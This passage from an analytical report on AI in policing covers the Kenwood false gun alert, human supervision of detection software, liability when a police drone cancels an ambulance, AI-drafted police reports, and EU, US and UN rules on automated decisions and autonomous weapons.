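- 7:17: the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct.
- 7:23: the first police officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

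The reviewers did their job as supervisors by recognizing that the alert was false and cancelling it within about two minutes. Police still arrived 17 minutes later because the cancellation did not stop everyone who had received the alert from acting on it.

The Banner reports the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The notification went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed the link to the video, and enlarged the image. The principal missed a second text saying that the reviewers had cancelled the alert, which is easy to do while zooming in on a phone screen. The principal then tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

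The precinct received a report of a person with a weapon, but not the reviewers' conclusion that there was none. Allen recalls about eight police cars arriving and officers pointing guns at him as he put his hands up, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. They handcuffed and searched him. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage of officers studying the alert picture after the search. Several thought the object looked more like a bag than a gun. By then they knew he was unarmed, but seeing the picture on the way might have made them less sure of the threat.

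The superintendent said that the program did what it was supposed to do, which was to raise an alert for people to check. That is a fair description of the first two minutes, but the arrangement as a whole failed by the measure parents care about, because armed officers surrounded a boy who was holding a snack. The investigators found no bias in the software, which they said had reacted to the position and angle of his hand. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. His grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which can't be determined by examining the software.

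The Inspector General recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff view the alerts in one app, and train staff twice a year. Training alone seems a weak remedy for a message that is easy to miss. Two changes would work even if the principal had forgotten the training. The app could replace the picture with the word "cancelled" as soon as a reviewer closes the alert, and the precinct could call the reviewers before sending armed officers.

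### Unaided people also make mistakes

Officers and dispatchers make mistakes that software doesn't cause. A stand-in call-taker in Lowell missed the word "shooting", and a person at Kenwood overlooked the cancellation. These mistakes are a good reason not to expect perfection from a supervised machine, but they don't show that adding one improves matters, because it may create situations that would not otherwise have arisen. Without Omnilert, probably no one would have mistaken Allen's snack for a gun that evening.

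The county's figures are also the best argument for having reviewers. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If the software had called the police directly each time, it would have sent them to schools thousands of times without good reason. So a human check that sometimes fails can still prevent much harm. Green would presumably answer that replacing software that is wrong this often matters more than supervising it. Whether that is right depends partly on how many real guns the software finds, how many the cameras miss, and how many the reviewers wrongly dismiss.

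A fair test of human supervision would give the same cases to people working alone, to the machine working alone, and to the two together, and count both false alarms and missed emergencies. The two together won't necessarily do best, because a supervisor may accept the machine's mistakes and reject its correct answers.

### Designs that improve joint performance

One of the few supervision designs with good evidence behind it is to ask the supervisor for a preliminary judgement before showing her the machine's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help. In a system like Omnilert, a reviewer might see the picture without a label and say what the student is holding before learning that the software flagged a possible gun. The system would have to mix in ordinary pictures, because otherwise she would soon work out that every picture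 comes from an alert. The method also takes time, so it suits a reviewer with two minutes better than an officer with eight seconds.

Giving the machine more of the routine work can also help if the supervisor then has to step in less often. In *Plan or not*, robots that could plan for themselves needed less of their supervisors' attention, so each person could manage more of them. But handing over this work doesn't make the supervisor any better at recognising a bad plan.

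Other proposals are promising but less well tested. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, work shifts that protect supervisors' attention, and practice that maintains their skills. Zhou and colleagues claim that one operator can effectively supervise several patrol robots by using their AI tool to review the robots' video. Their model detected events more accurately than the general-purpose model they compared it with. They also gathered favourable opinions in interviews, but these don't show how many emergencies an operator would miss while watching several robots at once.

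Police could measure how well a supervisor catches errors by planting some in her normal work, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons into baggage scans. For example, a training system could occasionally show a drone pilot a false gun alert, or an emergency wrongly marked as harmless, without sending officers to either. The force would record how many of these errors she caught and how long she took, first with one drone, then two, then four. If she caught nine errors in ten with two drones but only six in ten with four, the force would have good reason to limit her to two, even if the FAA allowed four.

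## Reporting, responsibility and the law on automated decisions

Even a well-supervised machine will sometimes hurt someone or fail to send help. If police force kills or seriously injures a person, Principle 22 of the Basic Principles requires the police to send a detailed report promptly to the authorities that review such cases. Governments must also ensure that independent authorities can pursue the case. Principle 23 gives the injured person, or the dependants of someone killed, access to an independent process that includes the courts. Amnesty International adds that superiors and the agency must be accountable, as well as the officer who used force.

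The duty to investigate has a firmer legal basis than the Basic Principles alone. In *McCann*, the European Court of Human Rights derived it from the right to life, and Human Rights Watch notes that the UN Human Rights Committee treats a failure to investigate as a possible breach in itself. Later European judgments call for investigators who are independent of the people involved, act promptly, and include the family enough to protect its interests.

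After the Moscow theatre siege, the Court faulted Russia's investigation as well as its rescue effort. Officials had destroyed the planning team's working papers and never disclosed the formula of the gas. Cameras in the theatre could have recorded when the hostages lost consciousness, but not the planners' reasons for telling the medics so little.

### What recordings can and cannot supply

Suppose the drone over the supermarket car park has fired its electric-shock darts at the man with the knife. Its log could show, to a fraction of a second, when the knife left his hand, when the drone fired and when it called an ambulance. A frightened officer might misremember the order. The police can also give the family's lawyer a copy of the log. But the camera records only what is in front of it, so the footage could leave out a shopper behind the drone whose scream made the man turn.

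Someone also has to watch the video from police body cameras. In a year-long trial in London, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of it, and prosecutors were often unable to view the footage. To test whether AI could help, Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, gave four systems 27 public recordings from British police body cameras, totaling 118 minutes. Each system had to list events, such as a handcuffing or the use of a Taser, and write down who said what. All four took less than 39 seconds per minute of video. But the recordings did not support 13.6% of the events the best system listed, and it attributed 27.7% of the utterances to the wrong kind of speaker.

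If a transcript attributes the words "I've dropped it" to an officer, an investigator may not realise that the suspect was trying to surrender. The sample was small and mostly showed serious, publicised incidents, so the error rates may not apply to routine patrols. However, serious incidents are the ones that get investigated. Every system did worse with noisy audio, and *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) likewise found that transcription became less accurate in chaotic, high-stakes scenes. Such software could help an investigator find the relevant part of a video, but she would still need to watch it.

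A log can also record the software's output, such as a hypothetical score of 87% for "knife" against a threshold of 80%. The score explains what triggered the shot but doesn't justify it. Human Rights Watch argues that nobody can currently trace and document the steps inside a deep learning system, a type of AI that learns patterns from data. An officer can give reasons for shooting, but she gives them afterwards and has an interest in making them sound justified.

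With software, unlike with an officer, investigators can run the same version on the same video again, replace the knife with a phone, and see whether the drone would still have fired. Guey and colleagues used a similar method when they changed one detail in each emergency call. A replay is possible only if the maker has kept that exact version, and even a perfect replay can't establish whether 80% was a defensible threshold for giving someone an electric shock. Somebody chose that number, perhaps months earlier, so investigators may need the minutes of a planning meeting as much as the video.

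### A cancelled ambulance

Responsibility can be harder to assign when a machine fails to send help. In a hypothetical case, a caller reports at 2 a.m. that a man is lying in an alley. An autonomous police drone flies there, and its software classifies the shape under a coat as rubbish, reports that the alley is clear and cancels the ambulance. Nobody is watching, because the police force stopped staffing the console at night to save money. A street cleaner finds the man at 5:30, and he dies in hospital.

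The operator switched the system on at ten o'clock and went to other duties, as her rota required. She never saw the alley, so she did little wrong unless she ignored a warning. Her commander, who approved unattended flights at night, is in a worse position if he knew about the manual's warning of poor performance in the dark, or knew that the drone had already missed two people that month. The agency let software cancel ambulances and never checked any of the cancelled calls. The maker designed a machine that reports "clear" when it should report "can't tell". A warning in the manual helps the maker's defence, but less so if its sales staff promised that the service needed no staff at night. The state must protect life through its laws and emergency services, and must investigate the death.

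Amnesty International argues that using autonomous weapons without effective human control would make accountability impossible, because nobody could reasonably foresee how such a weapon would react to every situation, and superior officers could neither prevent its unlawful acts nor reprimand it. Human Rights Watch also expects an "accountability gap". Both are writing about weapons, but the same reasoning would apply to the drone in the alley. Whether this reasoning is right depends on the kind of responsibility involved.

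### Criminal fault

The argument is most convincing for criminal law. A machine can't go to prison, and for serious offences a prosecutor usually has to prove that a particular person intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent. Human Rights Watch accepts that people who deployed an autonomous weapon to kill unlawfully could probably face prosecution. It is concerned about killings that nobody intended or foresaw.

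Under Principle 24, superior officers are responsible if they knew, or should have known, that officers under their command were using force unlawfully and did not do all they could to stop it. Human Rights Watch thinks this kind of rule works poorly for machines, because a commander can't predict what a machine will do or punish it afterwards.

But the commander in the example only had to foresee that software with a known weakness in the dark would eventually miss someone, not that it would lead to the death in this alley. He could have prevented it by staffing the console. A driver with bad brakes can't predict whom he will hit either. A gap in responsibility remains if the commander tested the system carefully and it then failed in a way nobody had reason to expect. This is similar to a well-trained officer making an honest mistake, where often nobody is guilty of a crime either.

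Prosecutors may also charge the person who is easiest to blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the employee in the driver's seat but not the company. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was at fault for looking at her phone, but federal accident investigators also criticised the company's safety procedures. If the police force in the example had kept one tired officer at the console, that officer would probably be the first suspect.

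### Civil liability

The dead man's family could sue for compensation without proving a crime. Human Rights Watch doubts that civil claims would succeed against programmers and manufacturers, partly because American law protects defence contractors. One exception to liability covers suppliers that followed specifications approved by the United States government and warned it of known dangers, and another covers combat. These exceptions are weak grounds for expecting a gap in local policing, because city police are not part of the federal government and their work is not combat. Human Rights Watch's stronger argument is that few families can afford experts to examine software whose workings the maker keeps secret.

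European law is becoming more favourable to such families. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. If a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume that the product was defective.

A claim against the police can be harder to win, even when no machine is involved. In 2009 Joanna Michael called the emergency number in Wales because her former partner was threatening her. The call-taker did not pass on his threat to kill her, a second police force gave the call a lower priority, and her former partner stabbed her to death before officers arrived. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the police had owed her no duty of care in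 negligence, but it allowed her family's human rights claim to go to trial. English courts are more willing to hold an ambulance service liable once it has accepted a call, or to hold the police liable for making someone's situation worse. The drone arguably made the situation worse by cancelling help that was on its way. The family's claim would depend more on these distinctions than on whether a person or software misjudged the scene.

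### State responsibility

A state can be responsible even when no individual is at fault. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in *McCann* without faulting the soldiers who fired, and in *Finogenov* it ordered Russia to pay compensation without tracing any death to a particular failure. International law treats the conduct of the police as the conduct of the state, so a government couldn't escape responsibility by pointing out that software had cancelled the ambulance. The family would still have to show that the authorities had organised the service badly, since one mistake doesn't automatically violate the right to life.

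Amnesty's claim that accountability would be impossible is therefore too strong. Human Rights Watch argues that accountability should also deter future violations and give victims the satisfaction of seeing someone punished. Compensation from public funds may do neither, and a commander who pays nothing and keeps his job has less reason to staff the console in future.

Amnesty supports its claim with the example of American drone strikes in Pakistan, where it says unlawful killings were seldom investigated. Crews controlled those drones, so the example also shows that secrecy and official reluctance can block accountability even when a human made the decision. A police force could reduce the problem by naming one officer who must approve each unattended use, record the machine's known limits, and answer for any use beyond those limits.

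### Reports written by AI

A police report is often the only official record of an incident, and it can influence pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy, according to Ferguson's *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). Some American officers now let software write the first draft. The most studied product is Draft One, made by the Taser manufacturer Axon.

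*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how Axon's Draft One writes police reports. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and the officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether she made an arrest. A language model (ChatGPT 4 at the time of the study) then writes a narrative with sections on the background, the officer's actions, the suspect's reactions and the grounds for suspicion. Axon says the drafts contain gaps for the officer to fill and deliberate errors for her to correct. She edits the text and confirms that it is accurate.

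Because the software works from sound, its draft may not mention that a man silently lowered his knife. The officers in the study learned to describe aloud what they saw and did. This gives the software more information, but if an officer shouts "he's reaching for it", her words may end up in the report even if she was mistaken.

The study was a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, with 42 officers who used Draft One and 43 who did not. Across 755 reports, the software did not significantly change how long officers took to write them. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result. Adams and colleagues planned the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes on reports that had averaged about 55 minutes, so it could have missed a smaller one.

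Axon's advertising quoted a claim by police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Adams suspected this number was flimsy because it came from officers' own estimates. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, gives the same department's averages as 8 minutes with the software and 23 without, a 65% cut. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. Their deputy chief said the time officers spent reviewing drafts reduced the savings, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Techdirt reports that Manchester also stopped using it.

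Accuracy matters more than speed after a death. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that criticises AI report-writing tools, describes a study where 92 senior officers rated 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with one such tool, Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports were AI-assisted, and rated their overall quality about the same as the others but their accuracy lower (p = .038). This is suggestive, but the officers rated five qualities. If the ratings were independent, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one difference this large by luck alone. According to the ACLU's account, the officers also rated only how accurate the reports seemed. Comparing each report with the video would be a stronger test.

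Two American states have responded with disclosure laws. A 2025 Utah law requires a disclaimer on reports written with generative AI, and the officer must certify that she has checked the report. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires a notice on every page and the officer's signature, and the department must keep the first draft. The blog Fluent Nonsense argues that disclosure alone doesn't deal with inaccuracy or with officers who sign reports they didn't write. Keeping the draft helps with the second problem, because a defence lawyer can see what, if anything, the officer changed.

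These laws rely on an officer knowing enough about the incident to check the text. Someone could certify that a report matched the drone's log, but no officer was in the alley to confirm that the log was accurate.

### European rules on automated decisions

Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 law on how police handle personal data, comes closest to a general rule on delegation. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person. EU or national law may allow exceptions but must then provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

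A camera drone that flies to a collision by itself probably doesn't significantly affect the drivers, but cancelling an ambulance certainly affects the man who needs it. His family would still have to show that the software had processed personal data about him, which could be disputed if it had classified him as rubbish.

In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a police force to avoid Article 11 with the kind of token approval that Green describes. The case concerned a similar rule in the General Data Protection Regulation, and the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A court might reason in the same way about a dispatcher who always follows the priority set by the software. The Regulation, rather than the Directive, normally covers ambulance and fire services.

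The right to human intervention in Article 11 protects people best from decisions that someone can still reverse. If software wrongly puts a person on a watch list, an official can remove the name, but the right doesn't help someone whom a machine has already shot.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with emergency services, and its list of high-risk systems includes software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritises police, firefighters and medical aid, or triages emergency patients. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every dispatch, and Green's evidence casts doubt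 on how many errors a supervisor would catch.

The AI Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police if this requirement would be disproportionate. The Act's high-risk list has no entry specifically for police machines that use force.

The duties for listed systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force that July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European dispatch centre can adopt a listed system without meeting these duties, though data protection law still applies.

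### American limits on armed machines

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 11 for policing. Its clearest limits concern weapons. Federal law forbids flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the aviation regulator's permission. Virginia generally bars its police from deploying weaponised drones, so Chesterfield County's ban on arming its drones is in line with state law. North Dakota's 2015 law bans lethal weapons on police drones, but not less-lethal ones.

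A 2021 California law requires a local elected body to approve a public policy before the police use certain military equipment, including remotely controlled ground vehicles and drones. This is why San Francisco's supervisors had to vote on a policy for their police department's robots.

The bans in Virginia and North Dakota depend on what the drone carries, regardless of who makes the decisions. Virginia's law would stop an officer from using a drone with a gun even if she controlled every shot, but it wouldn't stop an unarmed drone from cancelling an ambulance by itself.

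### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. When its parties extended it to civil wars in 2001, they excluded riots and other internal disturbances, so it doesn't cover policing. Another possible safeguard is the legal review that states must give new weapons under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but Amnesty International notes that this doesn't extend to police equipment. It also objects that soldiers often carry out policing, and that police operations sometimes use weapons built for war.

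The 2001 amendment allows later protocols to set their own scope, so states could include policing in a new protocol on autonomous weapons despite the exclusion. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

That rule shaped the outcome of the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate covers *lethal* autonomous weapons, so even a protocol that applied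 to policing might not cover the electric-shock darts and pepper rounds that police robots are more likely to carry.

In October, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, to support a call for negotiations. Some observers therefore want states to consider a process outside the convention. Human Rights Watch wants states to decide on its proposed ban by vote and to apply it to policing as well as war. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the main arms producers could stay out.

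### What the law reserves to a person

Existing law explicitly assigns few tasks to humans. More often, it requires an authority to achieve a result or to have someone available who can intervene.

| Duty | Main legal rule | Does it reserve the task to a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering calls and dispatching help | EU limits on solely automated decisions; AI Act oversight from December 2027 | No, but a person may have to be able to intervene |
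| Choosing the time and place | Duty of precaution | Not explicitly; the state must plan properly |
| Using force | Necessity and proportionality; UN standards written for human officials | Arguably for lethal force; less clearly for milder force |
| Searching | Aviation and data protection rules | No |
| Triage | AI Act oversight from December 2027 | No |
| Bringing medical aid | Principle 5(c) and the right to life | No; officials must ensure that aid arrives |
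| Notifying relatives | Principle 5(d) | No; the preference for a visit comes from police practice |
| Reporting and investigating | Principles 22 and 23; the right to life; state laws on AI-written reports | Yes for independent review and, in Utah and California, for checking the report |

The human role is clearest after the event. Software can assemble the evidence, but an independent authority has to question witnesses and decide whether to prosecute, and the family must be able to go to court.

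The legal case for reserving lethal force to people is strong but relies on interpretation. The Basic Principles presume, but do not state, that the official using force is human. The UN Human Rights Committee's statement against autonomous weapons at assemblies is authoritative, but it interprets a treaty that doesn't mention machines. A government that wanted to arm an autonomous police robot would face serious legal objections, but most countries have no statute written to prohibit it.
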